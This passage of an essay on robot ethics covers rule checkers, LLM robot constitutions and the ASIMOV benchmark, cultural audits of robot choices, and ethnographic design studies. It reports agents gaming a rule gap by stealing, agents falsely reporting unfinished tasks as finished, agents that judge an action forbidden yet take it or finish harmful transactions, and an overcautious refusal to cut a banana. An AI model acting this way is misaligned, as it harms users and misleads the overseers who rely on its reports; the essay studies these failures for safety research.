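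The agent still learns everything the norm doesn't mention, including the route, the order of the errands and any way round the rule. Pharmacy World lets the agent steal money from the bank, which saves the step of asking the teller. An agent trained with this checker would therefore steal the money and then pay the pharmacist in full. A rule set for an ordinary program can have the same gap, but a learning agent is much more likely to exploit it because it searches for the fastest permitted behaviour.

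Adding a norm against stealing money would fix this. Conflicting norms, such as ALMI's rules for falls and smoke alarms, are harder to fix because the checker would rule out every action. Designers could rank the norms in advance, as they did for the unmanned aircraft. They could also use the learned values to resolve the conflict, but then the robot's rewards would determine whether it calls for help, with no guarantee from the checker.

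## Robots run by language models under written constitutions

Unlike the agent in Pharmacy World, which started with no information about what a shop is for, a large language model starts with patterns from an enormous amount of human writing, much of it about shops, illness and how people treat each other. It can therefore often identify the norm that applies to a scene no programmer described. Robot makers now use such models to plan a robot's actions, and some researchers also give the model a robot constitution to apply to those actions.

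Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, recall that in 2009 roboticists dismissed building in Asimov's laws because "they are in English – how the heck do you program that?" A language model can process English, so nobody has to define "harm" in terms of distance and time before a robot can be given the First Law. The model instead interprets the word afresh each time, which leaves no definition that anyone could read, dispute or check.

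### From a sentence to a movement

A language model extends a text one piece at a time, usually a word or part of a word. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next piece and selects one. A vision-language model also accepts pictures, so it can answer a question about a photograph. A vision-language-action model, or action model for short, takes words and pictures and outputs motor commands.

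Google DeepMind's robots use both kinds of vision model. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, describes a humanoid, Apptronik's Apollo 2, responding to the request "put the watering can into the green bin in the bottom shelf". With a planner and an action model working together, such a request would go through five steps:

1. The planner, a vision-language model named Gemini Robotics ER 2, receives the request and live video of the room.
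2. It breaks the request into smaller tasks, such as walking to the table and picking up the can.
3. It sends the first task, in words, to the action model.
4. The action model turns those words and the current images into movements of the legs, arms and fingers.
5. The planner watches the video to estimate how far the task has got, then retries it or starts the next one.

*Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) explains that the planner uses the action model as one tool among several. Developers can also give the planner navigation software, web search or any function they write, which could include one that places an emergency call.

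None of these steps includes an explicit check on whether the can should go in the bin. Suppose the can still holds weedkiller, and a toddler is sitting by the shelves. The planner may well flag the danger anyway, because its training text contains so many warnings about poison and small children. But another model might not, particularly one small enough to run at the speed a robot needs. Sermanet and colleagues want a constitution partly for this reason, as a common standard for models that have learned different things.

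### A check before the robot moves

Sermanet and colleagues put the constitution at the start of the prompt, the text a model receives before it answers. They then add an image, a description of the robot's role and an instruction, and ask whether the instruction violates the constitution. In one example, a robot chef is told to leave the kitchen with the stove on. Gemini 1.5 Pro, the model behind most of their results, answered that this was a violation because an unattended stove is a fire hazard. It cited the relevant rule and proposed turning the stove off first.

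The answer is a choice between the words "True" and "False", so the model's probabilities for them can serve as a measure of confidence. In its simplest form, before any calibration, such a violation score is

$$v = \frac{P(\text{True})}{P(\text{True}) + P(\text{False})}$$

Somebody still has to decide how high a score must be to stop the robot, much as a designer chose the distress threshold in the curtain rule.

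Sermanet and colleagues also sketch a robot with a separate "safety brain", which they have not built. This second model would check each instruction from the planner, and the instruction would reach the motors only if the model found no violation. ALMI's guardrails do the same job with SLEEC rules. If the picture or the description identified the weedkiller, the safety brain would probably block the instruction under a general rule about hazards, even without a specific rule about weedkiller. It would let the instruction through if neither showed what was in the can.

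### Rules from imagined accidents

Michael Ahn and others wrote a robot constitution by hand in 2024. Sermanet and colleagues instead generated the rules, because they wanted to cover dangers that nobody would think to list. They started with ordinary scenes from videos recorded by robots and by people wearing head-mounted cameras. A vision-language model suggested a dangerous change to each scene, such as putting a chainsaw on the table or a small child beside the robot, and an image generator made the change.

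The vision-language model then generated several roles for the robot in the altered scene. For each role, it generated good, neutral and bad instructions and wrote rules to prevent the bad ones. One rule was "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being". The roles matter because picking up a chainsaw may be reasonable for a demolition robot but not for a robot butler clearing the dinner table.

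The procedure produces thousands of rules. The most successful way to combine them is to go through them one at a time, adding a rule to the constitution only if it isn't already covered and creates no ethical conflict.

The Andersons also derived principles from cases, but an ethicist had judged every case. In this system, a model generated the accident, labelled the bad instructions and wrote the rule. Someone who disputes the chainsaw rule can trace it to a picture but won't find a person who judged it to be right. Sermanet and colleagues therefore want people to review and edit a constitution before any robot uses it. One generated rule, "I should avoid touching door handles without adult supervision", would confine a care robot to one room, though Sermanet and colleagues point out that a health-care establishment might want to keep it.

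Longer constitutions are harder to review. The one with the best overall score has 128 entries and about 300,000 characters, the length of a short novel, and Sermanet and colleagues accept that this is too long for people to read and analyse.

### Amending a rule by trying to break it

Generated rules have gaps, and a language model can look for those too. In "auto-amending", the model invents a situation in which following a rule would be wrong, amends the rule to handle it, and repeats until it can't find another such situation. Applied to Asimov's First Law, this produced the case of a patient who needs life-saving surgery. A robot that may never injure a human being can't operate, so the amendment lets it minimize harm instead.

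ALMI's designers thought of the unconscious user themselves and added an exception to the fall rule. A language model could suggest that case in seconds and might also suggest the deaf user. LEGOS could test a set of rules only against harms that people had supplied, so a model that could keep generating difficult cases would be useful.

Auto-amending stops when the model generates no new ideas, but the rule may still have gaps. Each amendment also changes one rule without a systematic check of the others. Sermanet and colleagues found that rules grew wordier and more alike after ten rounds, and they left detecting conflicts between rules to future work.

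### The fallen user under a generated constitution

One published constitution, generated entirely from images, contains a conflict of this kind. The robot must not hesitate to seek assistance if a situation becomes unsafe, but it must also obtain consent before performing any action. These rules conflict when a user has fallen and refuses an ambulance. Another rule, to always prioritize people's safety and well-being, seems to favour calling the ambulance, unless well-being includes having one's refusals respected.

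If someone had translated the rules into logic, a formal checker could have detected this conflict before anyone installed them. A language model resolves the conflict when it arises, in whatever way its training makes most probable, and readily generates a justification. It might resolve the conflict differently if the prompt described the user as "declining help" instead of "lying on the floor".

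The constitution does better with the user who chokes at the table. Like ALMI's sample rules, it doesn't mention choking, but its rule about seeking assistance covers anything unsafe, and a language model has ample information that choking is unsafe. No other system so far could have applied a general rule to an emergency that its designers hadn't described in some form.

### What the ASIMOV benchmark asks

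Sermanet and colleagues published ASIMOV, a three-part benchmark (a standard set of test questions) for measuring how well models make such decisions. It is unrelated to DARPA's programme of the same name.

| Part | Where the questions come from | Example | Test instructions | With human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multimodal | altered scenes and new photographs | a recycling robot should ignore a watching child and crush the rubbish | 1,470 | 789 |
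| Injury | reports from US emergency departments | a woman of 68 should stand on the very edge of a chair to reach a shelf | 319 | 163 |
| Dilemmas | amended rules and science fiction | a superintelligent machine should take over the economy to make paper clips | 484 | 188 |

The model has to classify each instruction as undesirable or not. People voted on the right answer for 1,140 of the 2,273 test instructions. The training data contain about 2.9 million more instructions, which models generated and nobody labelled.

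Sermanet and colleagues define alignment as the share of answers that match the human labels. Those labels come from votes, so a high score shows agreement with one set of voters. The researchers say that voters should represent the people a robot will serve, and that a hospital may need different voters from a factory, but collecting votes from many places and groups was beyond the scope of their work.

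Most of the questions also have an answer that hardly anyone would dispute. Hardly anyone, for example, would recommend standing on the very edge of a chair. By Sharkey's test, many of these questions require common sense about safety and little moral judgement. The dilemmas come closer to requiring moral judgement, but they account for only 16 per cent of the human labels.

### How much a constitution helps

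The paper's headline figure is 84.3 per cent agreement for the best constitution. This is an average over two tests, and in one of them the researchers told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good. A model without a constitution does very badly on that test, so the average makes constitutions look more useful than they are for a robot in ordinary operation. The ordinary test gives these results for Gemini 1.5 Pro:

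| Constitution | Agreement with the human labels |
|---|---|
| None | 83.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% |
| Asimov's Three Laws after ten amendments | 81.5% |
| "Do no harm" | 86.3% |
| 128 generated entries after ten amendments | 87.7% |
| A two-line "Good Person" constitution after one amendment | 88.8% |

The longest constitution scores four points higher than no constitution, and a three-word constitution scores almost three points higher. Sermanet and colleagues conclude that a short constitution's score may reflect the model more than the rules. They also concede that the comparison is uneven, because they asked the model without a constitution whether an instruction was undesirable, which is vaguer than asking whether it broke a rule. Wording alone can matter more than the rules. A constitution named "You Decide" scored 76.1 per cent, well below the score with no constitution,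 although it presumably also leaves the decision to the model.

On the injury questions, a six-rule generated constitution raised Gemini's agreement from 89.7 to 94.7 per cent, a gain of about eight answers on 163 labelled instructions. The gain is small but encouraging, because the rules came from pictures and the questions from hospital reports, so the model wasn't just matching a rule to its source. The Three Laws lowered Gemini's score on the same questions by two points but raised GPT-4 Turbo's by about one and a half, so they are not yet much of a common standard for different models.

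The researchers also tested a live version with a camera but no robot. Their "Constitution Officer" joined a video call and judged instructions about objects on a table. It allowed a participant to cut a banana with a knife but blocked using the knife on a hand, which it gave a violation score of 92 per cent. On another occasion it refused to let anyone cut a banana because a rule protected fragile items. It also forbade cutting an egg because it classed an egg as a living thing. Sermanet and colleagues consider the banana refusal a failure of common sense, but not the egg refusal, because people disagree about eating animal products.

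### Newer tests and the robots of 2026

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) released a second version of the benchmark. Its realistic images and videos are based on injury reports and robots' operating limits, and some show a safe scene becoming dangerous. A model has to detect the danger, reason about it and trigger an intervention. It might have to recognise that a box is too heavy to lift, or that a child shouldn't be handed hot coffee.

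The newest version, ASIMOV-Agentic, came out with Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026. According to Parada, it tests whether a planner refuses unsafe uses of an action model, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks for human help when uncertain. The Andersons' programs lacked something like this last ability, since GenEth returned an answer even for cases on which ethicists disagree. Parada gives no scores and refers readers to a technical report.

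DeepMind did publish charts for two other safety tests. Utomo (2026) transcribed the values in *Gemini Robotics 2*, an article for the software vendor eesel.

| Model | Following safety instructions | Detecting people nearby |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | 97.9% | 93.0% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, its predecessor | 47.2% | 51.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.9% | 77.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 83.4% |

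If the transcription is right, DeepMind's planner went from following fewer than half of its safety instructions to following nearly all of them in about four months. These results come from DeepMind's own tests, which measure whether the planner keeps to a stated limit, such as a maximum weight, rather than whether it can decide what ought to happen. The improvement still matters, because a constitution is useless if the model doesn't follow instructions. Neither of DeepMind's two launch posts mentions a constitution.

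In the one result Hansen and Xu report with a physical robot, the planner halted a humanoid when a person came near and let it resume once the area was clear. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* treats such measures as layers, like slices of Swiss cheese, and assumes that each has holes but that a hazard rarely passes through every layer.

### Whom a robot helps first

The ASIMOV labels came from one set of voters, so they can't show whether a model adapts to different societies. Ng and Kasneci (2026) tested this in *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, using nine situations in which a robot must choose whom to help first. In one, a therapy robot chooses between a group of three residents with dementia and a single resident with dementia. In another, a rehabilitation robot chooses between a chief executive and a homeless patient.

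Ng and Kasneci's standard of comparison was the Moral Machine Experiment, in which about 2.3 million people decided whom a driverless car should spare in a crash. On average, people in every ranked country favoured the larger group, the young and those of higher status, but these preferences were much stronger in some countries than in others. Ng and Kasneci tested whether language models reproduce this ranking of countries when deciding whom a robot should help.

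The audit covered GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, Mistral Large and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite in four settings: the United States in English, China in Chinese, Japan in Japanese and Mexico in Spanish. Each model answered each question 100 times in each setting, under four styles of prompt, for 57,600 decisions in total. All were choices between A and B in text, with no robot involved.

To score the models, Ng and Kasneci compared countries two at a time. A pair is concordant if the model favours one side more often in the country whose people favour it more strongly, and discordant if it does the reverse. It is tied if the model treats the two countries identically. The score is

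$$\tau = \frac{\text{concordant} - \text{discordant}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

A perfect match scores 1, and a model whose answers do not depend on the country scores 0. The result was 0.086, so only about 74 more of the 864 pairs matched the human order than reversed it. Mistral Large scored highest, at 0.315, and DeepSeek R1 scored slightly below zero.

The models were also inconsistent from one setting to another. In nine of the 16 combinations of country and prompt, GPT-4o always gave the rehabilitation session to the homeless patient ahead of the executive. In 14 of the 16, it always rebooked a celebrity's ticket ahead of an ordinary traveller's. A person might defend either choice, but it is hard to think of a principle that would justify both.

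The overall score is less bad than it looks, because it penalizes a robot for treating everyone alike. In the hotel scenario, a robot has to evacuate either three people or one. Of 117 countries, Japan has the weakest preference for saving more people, but the majority there still prefers it. A model that always evacuates the three therefore agrees with the majority in both Japan and the United States, and the audit scores the pair as a tie. Treating people alike regardless of status might even be an improvement, since few care homes would want a robot to favour executives just because the public does. Ng and Kasneci say they aim to expose such patterns, not to prescribe the right answer.

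The audit also tested whether prompts could correct the models. Telling a model which country it was in did little, and telling it to reason step by step sometimes made its answers worse. Only examples of what people in that country tend to prefer helped consistently. Some improvement is unsurprising, because the examples hinted at the expected answers. But the result suggests that naming the place isn't enough, and that a constitution has to state a local norm for the norm to have any effect.

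Unequal treatment can also occur within one society. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024) follows earlier work which found that a robotics algorithm identified images of Black people as "human" less often than images of people of other races. That work covered few tasks, none typical of robots that interact with people. The new tests measure how language models discriminate when they determine how far a robot should stand from someone, what facial expression it should show, and whom it should rescue or assist at home. Separate tests cover requests that may be violent or illegal in context.

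A constitutional check would probably miss much of this discrimination. If a robot keeps one metre from most residents but two metres from residents of one ethnic group, each distance is acceptable by itself. The difference between the distances is wrong, but a safety brain that examines one instruction at a time never compares them. To detect it, people would have to test the robot with matched residents, as they would test an employer with matched job applications.

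### When the right answer doesn't reach the hand

Nearly all these results concern a model's verbal answers. Testing those answers can detect only the first of three kinds of failure that *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) describes. The first is bad reasoning, as when a robot plans to turn off a building's power outside scheduled maintenance. The second is bad movement despite a good plan, as when a robot crushes the crisps while picking up the bag. The third is a mismatch between reasoning and behaviour, as when a robot states a sensible plan and then does something else.

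A robot can make a good decision and still fail because it is clumsy. According to Utomo's transcription of DeepMind's results, Apollo 2 picked up objects from a table in 68.4 per cent of attempts and from the floor in 45.7 per cent. At the latter rate, a robot that correctly decided to move the weedkiller off the floor, away from the toddler, would fail more often than not. The planner scored 74 per cent when a human operator carried out its instructions with the robot's body, and 60 per cent when the action model did. Utomo suggests that the human makes up for ambiguous instructions and recovers from a bad grasp.

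Most of the evidence on disagreement between reasoning and behaviour comes from software agents rather than robots. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) sets out a way to measure this disagreement. The experimenter asks a model, as an observer, what somebody ought to do in a situation, then makes the model the agent in the same situation and records its choice. The test compares that choice with the model's own judgement, so it works even where people disagree about the right answer. Researchers could test a care robot in the same way, by asking it whether a confused user's refusal of help after a fall should stand and later staging that situation.

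*SEAM* (2026) reports that agents operating websites often identified a harm, sometimes in their own written reasoning, and then confirmed the harmful transaction. They answered that they should stop in 29 to 45 per cent of harmful tasks when the crucial fact about a person was on the current page, but in only 2 to 14 per cent when they had read the same kind of fact in an email several screens earlier. A comparable case for a home robot would be serving biscuits in the afternoon after somebody mentioned a nut allergy at breakfast. The robot could also store a user's wish never to go back to hospital, which ALMI could not, but that wish may have little effect on what the robot does when she later falls.

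Access to tools seems to make models less likely to refuse harmful requests. Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026), in *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, tested leading vision-language models on three safety benchmarks. All of them failed to refuse more often when they could use tools, by up to 68.7 per cent in relative terms (for example, a rise from 10 per cent to nearly 17 per cent). The tools only zoomed in on images or tagged them, but a robot's planner uses its action model as a tool in the same general way.

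People also can't rely on an agent's own account of what it did. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a two-week trial in which 20 researchers worked with agents that could send email and run programs. In several cases an agent reported that it had finished a task when the computer's state showed that it hadn't. The "ethical black box" on the walking robots recorded the comparisons that had determined each choice, whereas a language model's explanation is more generated text and may not describe what caused the action.

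Researchers have begun to build equivalent tests for robots. *ConflictVLA-Bench* (2026) examines how action models behave when an instruction rests on a false premise, and *EmbodiSafety* (2026) covers both how robots understand risk and how they respond to it.

*Says Block, Still Acts* (2026) studied language-model agents that judged an action forbidden and still preferred to take it. Information about the danger was still present inside the model when it chose. Interventions that strongly changed the model's judgements had much less effect on its choice of action than interventions aimed at the choice itself. If robots work the same way, a better constitution in the planner's prompt could improve what a robot says about calling an ambulance but have little effect on whether it calls one.

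That is an argument for putting the check between the planner and the motors, where Sermanet and colleagues draw their safety brain and where Arkin put his governor. A check there works whatever the planner's reasons were, but it can only stop or replace an action the planner proposes. If the planner recognises that a woman on the floor needs help but goes on wiping the table, the check will not intervene, because wiping a table is not wrong in itself.

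## Ethnographic and visual studies of how robots are designed

Routine design decisions can be part of the reason a robot keeps wiping a table while a woman lies on the floor. Its designers chose where its cameras point, how often its software checks for people and which jobs it may interrupt, probably without thinking of these as ethical decisions. Some anthropologists and design researchers argue that values enter a robot through such everyday choices, and that anyone who wants better robots has to study the design work and change it.

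Ethnographic and visual studies can improve the questions designers ask and the requirements they write, but they don't give the robot a decision procedure. An ethnographer might find that users want the robot to ask twice before it phones anybody, and engineers could turn that into a requirement. The robot would still need a rule, a learned policy or a language model to act on it. ALMI's first rule for falls had a fault at the requirements stage, because it didn't account for a user who can't answer.

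### Five months with a robotic cell

In *Toward a pragmatic and social engineering ethics*, Jessica Sorenson (2019) describes five months of fieldwork among the engineers of HECHO, a Danish industrial robotics project. They were developing a robotic cell, a workstation built around an industrial robot. She followed the cell wherever people worked on it, from conference rooms and electrical workshops to demonstration halls, factory floors and lunch rooms.

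Sorenson observed the engineers, read their documents and interviewed them. She also used object elicitation, in which participants mapped the cell and its parts for her. They variously saw the cell as a product, a research object or a source of labour, and Sorenson thinks these differences affected the decisions people made about it.

Ethics hardly came up until the researcher asked about it. The engineer who oversaw all robot development at his institute told her that it was "one of those things you mark off". He considered a machine ethical if it met the safety regulations and carried the CE mark (a manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU requirements). Other engineers also equated ethics with physical safety. Many thought ethics was important but not part of their job, and one said the team didn't consider "things like pride and social interaction". The engineers had taken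 courses on regulations, safety and law, but none on ethics.

When Sorenson pressed the engineers on where ethics could enter a project, many pointed to the initial decision whether to build the robot. On that view, nothing they did afterwards was an ethical decision. Yet she saw them make decisions all the time. For example, they discussed which type of LED should signal the cell's state to its operators, changed it, and discussed it again. An operator may have to read those lights for a whole shift, but the engineers' design discussions were only about how the cell would function, not how it would affect the people working beside it.

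If a team chooses LEDs that only an expert can interpret, it has unknowingly decided who can operate the cell, even though the choice is hardly a moral dilemma.

### Workers who refused the automation

Sorenson then held a second round of interviews, in which she told the engineers about robots that had harmed somebody's work. This led them to talk more freely, and they began to tell similar stories.

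One engineer had heard about a shipyard that bought a robot to weld pipes together in a T shape. The welders earned more for that difficult seam than for simpler ones, so the robot took their best-paid work, and they sabotaged the robot. The engineer thought the company could have prevented the sabotage by changing how it paid the welders.

Another had helped to automate a small step in bending sheet metal. Workers used to type in numbers from a drawing, and the new software did it for them. Three years later, the workers were still typing in the numbers themselves. They enjoyed getting a new part to work and felt that entering the numbers was a skilled contribution, whereas loading metal into the machine was not.

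A specification for the sheet-metal software would presumably have required it to transfer the numbers correctly, and a program could meet that requirement even if no one ever used it. The shipyard case is harder for designers, because the remedy was to change the pay scale, and no change to the robot would have solved the problem. Both engineers accepted that thinking about the workers beforehand might have helped.

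They did not accept responsibility, though, and neither did their colleagues. The software developers pointed to the system integrators, who install robots in factories. The integrators pointed to the customer, and the customer pointed to the government. One integrator told Sorenson that he would feel bad about a harmful outcome but wouldn't feel responsible for it. Each had a point, since a programmer can't set a shipyard's wages, but nobody talks to the welders if everyone passes responsibility on.

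### An ethnographer who intervenes

Professional codes tell engineers to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". Sorenson objects that this describes an attitude and doesn't help with any particular decision. The codes also address the individual engineer, although groups make most design decisions. She cites research in which instructing engineers to follow a code made no difference to their decisions.

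She proposes that ethnographers join design projects, because she would rather change engineers' work than their character. The ethnographers would tell engineers about operators' experiences, raise human values in discussions and point out technical decisions that affect those values. Engineers already argue about functional values such as flexibility, which in HECHO meant how easily the cell could be adapted. An ethnographer could ask who the flexibility is for. A flexible cell might suit small firms and inexperienced operators, so flexibility can also serve the human value of inclusion.

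One precedent is the 2007 work of Jacob Buur and Larisa Sitorus, who brought machine operators into direct conversation with engineers and used fieldwork video to get the engineers to reconsider their designs.

Sorenson noticed that the HECHO engineers paid more attention to ethics and got better at spotting clashes of values, but she reports no change to the cell. Her study is good evidence that an outsider with the right stories can start a conversation about ethics that engineers don't start themselves. It leaves open whether such conversations affect the design of the machine.

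*Disengagement with ethics in robotics as a tacit form of dehumanisation* offers the working hypothesis that roboticists who avoid ethics contribute to a wider dehumanisation of people. Sorenson's interviews fit a milder explanation. The engineers sympathised with the workers but had no training in ethics, little authority and no meeting where anyone expected them to raise the subject.

### A child, an educator and an angle

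Jamie Wallace, also at Aarhus University, studied the engineers' pictures using visual ethnography, which examines a group through the images it makes and uses. In *Ethics and inscription in social robot design*, Wallace (2019) looked at 277 papers from four successive years of the International Conference on Social Robotics, where researchers present robots meant to interact with people. He studied the papers' inscriptions, which are the photographs, diagrams, formulas and pieces of code that designers use to represent their work, and sorted the images into four classes.

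| Class of image | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Photographs of experiments | where the people and the robot were, and how the robot was built |
| Images of gaze | a person and a robot looking at each other |
| Sequences | conditions that change from one picture to the next |
| Diagrams | geometry, computational logic or software architecture |

The classes often overlap, because researchers draw arrows on photographs or put a photograph next to a diagram. Wallace's main example comes from a paper by Cazzato and others on developing software to detect joint attention between a therapist and a child while a robot is present.

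The photograph on the left, taken from directly above, shows two people in front of a table with a Nao robot on it. One faces the robot, and the other faces the first person. Dashed arrows mark the assumed direction of each person's gaze. On the right, ovals labelled "NAO", "Educator" and "Autistic child" replace the robot and the people. The same two arrows connect them, and β marks the angle between the arrows.

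The reduction happens in stages. The ceiling camera can't record facial expressions. The arrows then reduce two people's attention to two directions. The ovals remove their bodies, and β replaces both directions with one number. By the end, nobody can tell whether the child is curious, frightened or bored, or what he makes of the adult next to him.

Wallace grants that this can seem entirely reasonable, since computer scientists want working algorithms, which need concrete data. But he worries about the effect of putting the two pictures side by side. He borrows Roland Barthes's phrase "the third meaning", which Barthes connected with film editing, for a meaning that arises only from combining the images. Here the photograph makes the diagram look true to life, while itself coming to look like geometry. Readers come away feeling certain and lose sight of the uncertain human part of the scene.

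### Why a better rule can't restore what the measure omits

This matters for formal specification, and the point can be put exactly. Write $m(s)$ for everything the software records about a situation $s$, including what happened earlier. Whatever rules $f$ the designers write, they can use only $m(s)$ to determine the robot's response. For any two situations $s_1$ and $s_2$, therefore,

$$m(s_1) = m(s_2) \;\Rightarrow\; f(m(s_1)) = f(m(s_2))$$

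Suppose designers program a therapy robot to start its next exercise whenever the angle β lies within a certain range. A boy who stares at the robot because he likes it may produce the same β as one who stares because it scares him. If the software records only β, the robot will treat both boys identically under any set of rules. A model checker could confirm that the robot always starts when β is in range, and adding exceptions wouldn't help, because no exception could refer to the fear.

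The only remedy is to change $m$, for instance by adding a measure of distress. ALMI's designers did this when they added `userResponsive` to separate a user who refuses from one who can't answer. But first somebody has to notice that $m$ doesn't distinguish two different situations. Nothing in the diagram would suggest this to a team working from it, but someone who had spent a week in the therapy room would probably notice. This seems to be the best argument for fieldwork, and it should appeal even to an engineer with no interest in anthropology.

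Wallace calls for ways of drawing and writing that keep human values in view, but he doesn't give an example. A modest example would be a note next to β listing the situations it can't distinguish.

### A woman with her hands up

His other extended example, a photograph from a study of companionship for lonely older people, is less convincing. A woman sits on a bed in a makeshift room with both arms in the air, facing a prototype made of paper and cloth with a smiley face on one side. Wallace writes that she may be exercising on the robot's instructions, but that she also resembles somebody under arrest. The camera is above her, as a surveillance camera would be.

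Wallace chose to interpret the photograph himself and set aside the researchers' text. He read the picture in light of a published list of ethical concerns about robots and the elderly, including the loss of human contact and of control, and saw a robot with authority over a woman in a dehumanised space. The photograph shows how such an experiment can look to an outsider, which its designers might want to know, but it is weak evidence of how they treated the woman or how she felt. The researchers' text might have explained what she was doing with her arms.

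### Ethicists inside the project

Neither Sorenson nor Wallace belonged to a team that was building a robot. In embedded ethics, ethicists, social scientists and lawyers work inside a technical project throughout its development. Participatory design and value-sensitive design are older, related approaches. Participatory design involves future users in the design work. In value-sensitive design, a framework created by Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn, designers work out what the people affected care about and base the design on it.

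Breuer, Witz and colleagues (2024), in *Putting Embedded Ethics and Social Science into practice*, describe more than four years of embedded work at the Technical University of Munich. Their hosts were building GARMI, a humanoid robot for older people and their carers. Two of the roboticists were full members of the embedded group, which had its own grant and so didn't depend on its hosts for money.

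The engineers were already meeting care workers when the group arrived. They showed the workers videos, assured them that they had nothing to fear from the robot, and had them operate a robot arm in a simulated remote examination. The engineers also asked for feedback, but the sessions were mainly meant to make people comfortable with the technology. Breuer and colleagues objected that a session designed to win acceptance limits what engineers can learn from it. A nurse who spends an hour learning to steer the arm may never get to say that her patients need something else. *How Engineers' Imaginaries of Healthcare Shape Design and User Engagement* (2023) also discusses the problems with treating "acceptance" as the aim of user-centred design.

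The group also held a workshop in which three roboticists and three nursing experts built LEGO models of a future for care robots and discussed the values that should govern the robots' design. Later it ran focus groups with scenarios drawn from the laboratory's current research. Members of the public kept turning from these scenarios to superintelligence, or to robots replacing nurses altogether, so they said little that could guide the design of GARMI. The focus groups with health workers went better. The digressions bothered the roboticists more than they bothered the social scientists, who counted them as a finding.

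A data recorder for care robots is a more tangible product, and it could do for them what the "ethical black box" did for the walking robots. TUM's *Robotics in nursing care* says that engineers, social scientists, legal experts and, above all, the people who will interact with the robots play important parts in the recorder's development.

Embedding people for years is expensive. In a post for bidt, the Bavarian institute that funded the Munich group, the group's members recall being asked at a review how deeply and how often anyone can embed ethics. They concede that some projects may have to make do with outside consultants, but they expect an ethicist who comes in briefly or works through a checklist to miss a lot. For example, such an ethicist might miss that an extra component raises a robot's price so much that only a few of the people who need it can afford it.

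It also matters when ethicists join a project, because a team may already have chosen its values by the time they arrive. The Munich group joined its host project two years after it had started. In another German project, Nielsen, Langensiepen and colleagues (2022), in *Implementing ethical aspects in the development of a robotic system*, set out to identify ethical risks and requirements at the start of development, when the design should still be easy to change. *Towards Considerate Embodied AI* (2026) describes 14 weekly three-hour workshops in which people from different professions designed healthcare robots, moving from storyboards to cardboard models, which are much easier to criticise than a finished robot, and then to full-scale prototypes. In educational sessions, the non-engineers learned enough robotics to argue with the engineers.

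### The same behaviour in a hospital and a care home

The closest thing to a before-and-after test is Landuyt's (2026) student thesis, *From Moral Will to Moral Skill*. Landuyt worked inside a company that develops care robots and programmed a Tiago, the model that ALMI's designers used. He followed a version of value-sensitive design that takes its values from care ethics, which treats care as a relationship with a patient rather than a service to complete quickly.

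He interviewed 19 engineers and caregivers and found that they used the same words differently. The caregivers thought of "responsiveness" as a social quality, while the engineers treated it as something closer to a yes-or-no property of the machine. Both groups could therefore have agreed to require a responsive robot, and the result could still have disappointed the caregivers.

Landuyt's engineers were unlike Sorenson's. They wanted to serve patients and said so, but they couldn't measure a patient's experience the way they could measure the weight a robot lifts. One of them admitted that he didn't think much about values while developing the technology. The project lead said the team left that kind of evaluation until the last chance because it had no structure for doing it earlier. An engineer who builds care robots probably has more reason to think about patients than one who builds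 factory cells, so the two studies needn't conflict. But Sorenson's study suggests that engineers need somebody to raise the subject, while Landuyt's suggests that they need a way to measure values.

Landuyt drew up a chart that links care values to technical constraints, and then built a new navigation program. The standard planner concentrates on avoiding an immediate collision. His program generates 250 possible paths every 0.05 seconds, projects each of them three seconds ahead, and scores it with a cost:

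$$J = w_{\text{goal}} C_{\text{goal}} + w_{\text{safe}} C_{\text{obs}} + w_{\text{social}} C_{\text{momentum}}$$

The first term concerns reaching the destination and the second concerns obstacles. The third makes it costly for the robot to switch from one side of an approaching person to the other, so that she can tell early on which way it will pass her. (As printed, Landuyt's formula for this term makes the same side cheaper in every encounter. His explanation has the robot keep to whichever side it started on, so the program presumably takes that into account too.)

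The weights $w$ determine how much each consideration counts, and setting one can be a hidden value judgement. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a direct path past a resident has a goal cost of 2 and a social cost of 3, while a more considerate path has costs of 4 and 1. Both are equally safe, and $w_{\text{goal}}$ is 1. The direct path then totals $2 + 3w_{\text{social}}$ and the considerate one $4 + w_{\text{social}}$, so the robot takes the considerate path only if $w_{\text{social}}$ is greater than 1. An engineer who sets it to 0.5 because the robot then arrives sooner has decided whose convenience comes first, although the choice looks like tuning to anyone reading the code. Landuyt found that engineers make ethical decisions this way, as arbitrary constants, when they have no tool for making them openly.

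Twenty care receivers, caregivers and managers then compared the standard behaviour with the new one. They rated identical behaviour as safe in a hospital but rude in a care home. If that finding holds up, no single value of $w_{\text{social}}$ is right for both places, and the specification has to include the setting as a condition. An "unless" clause could easily express that condition, but the designers first had to learn that it was needed.

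In this case fieldwork did change how a robot moves, but the evidence that it moves better is weaker. Landuyt conducted the interviews, wrote the program and ran the evaluation, and he lists an uneven technical comparison among his limitations. The new planner also looks further ahead than the old one, so people might prefer it for reasons unrelated to care values. Running the new planner twice, once with $w_{\text{social}}$ set to zero, would isolate the effect of care ethics.

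### Other evidence that fieldwork changes robots

Such comparisons are rare. Breuer and colleagues acknowledge a common complaint that the literature on embedded research of all kinds rarely reports clear effects, especially practical changes in the technical work. *Integrative Social Robotics Hands-On* looks at an earlier step, reporting how a short introduction to a culturally and ethically minded approach affected the way people developed uses for robots.

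Studies of robots already in use are more informative. *Why Report Failed Interactions With Robots?!* (2025) reviews several. Mutlu and Forlizzi found substantial differences in how people in a hospital fitted a delivery robot into their work. Forlizzi and others found that people who treated a cleaning robot as social adopted it faster in their homes. An early study by Sabanovic and others observed social robots in natural settings, which challenged the designers' assumptions and eventually improved how the robots interacted with people. Only this last result concerns an improvement to the robots, and the review mentions no before-and-after measurements.

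*Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) draws four lessons from recent deployments:

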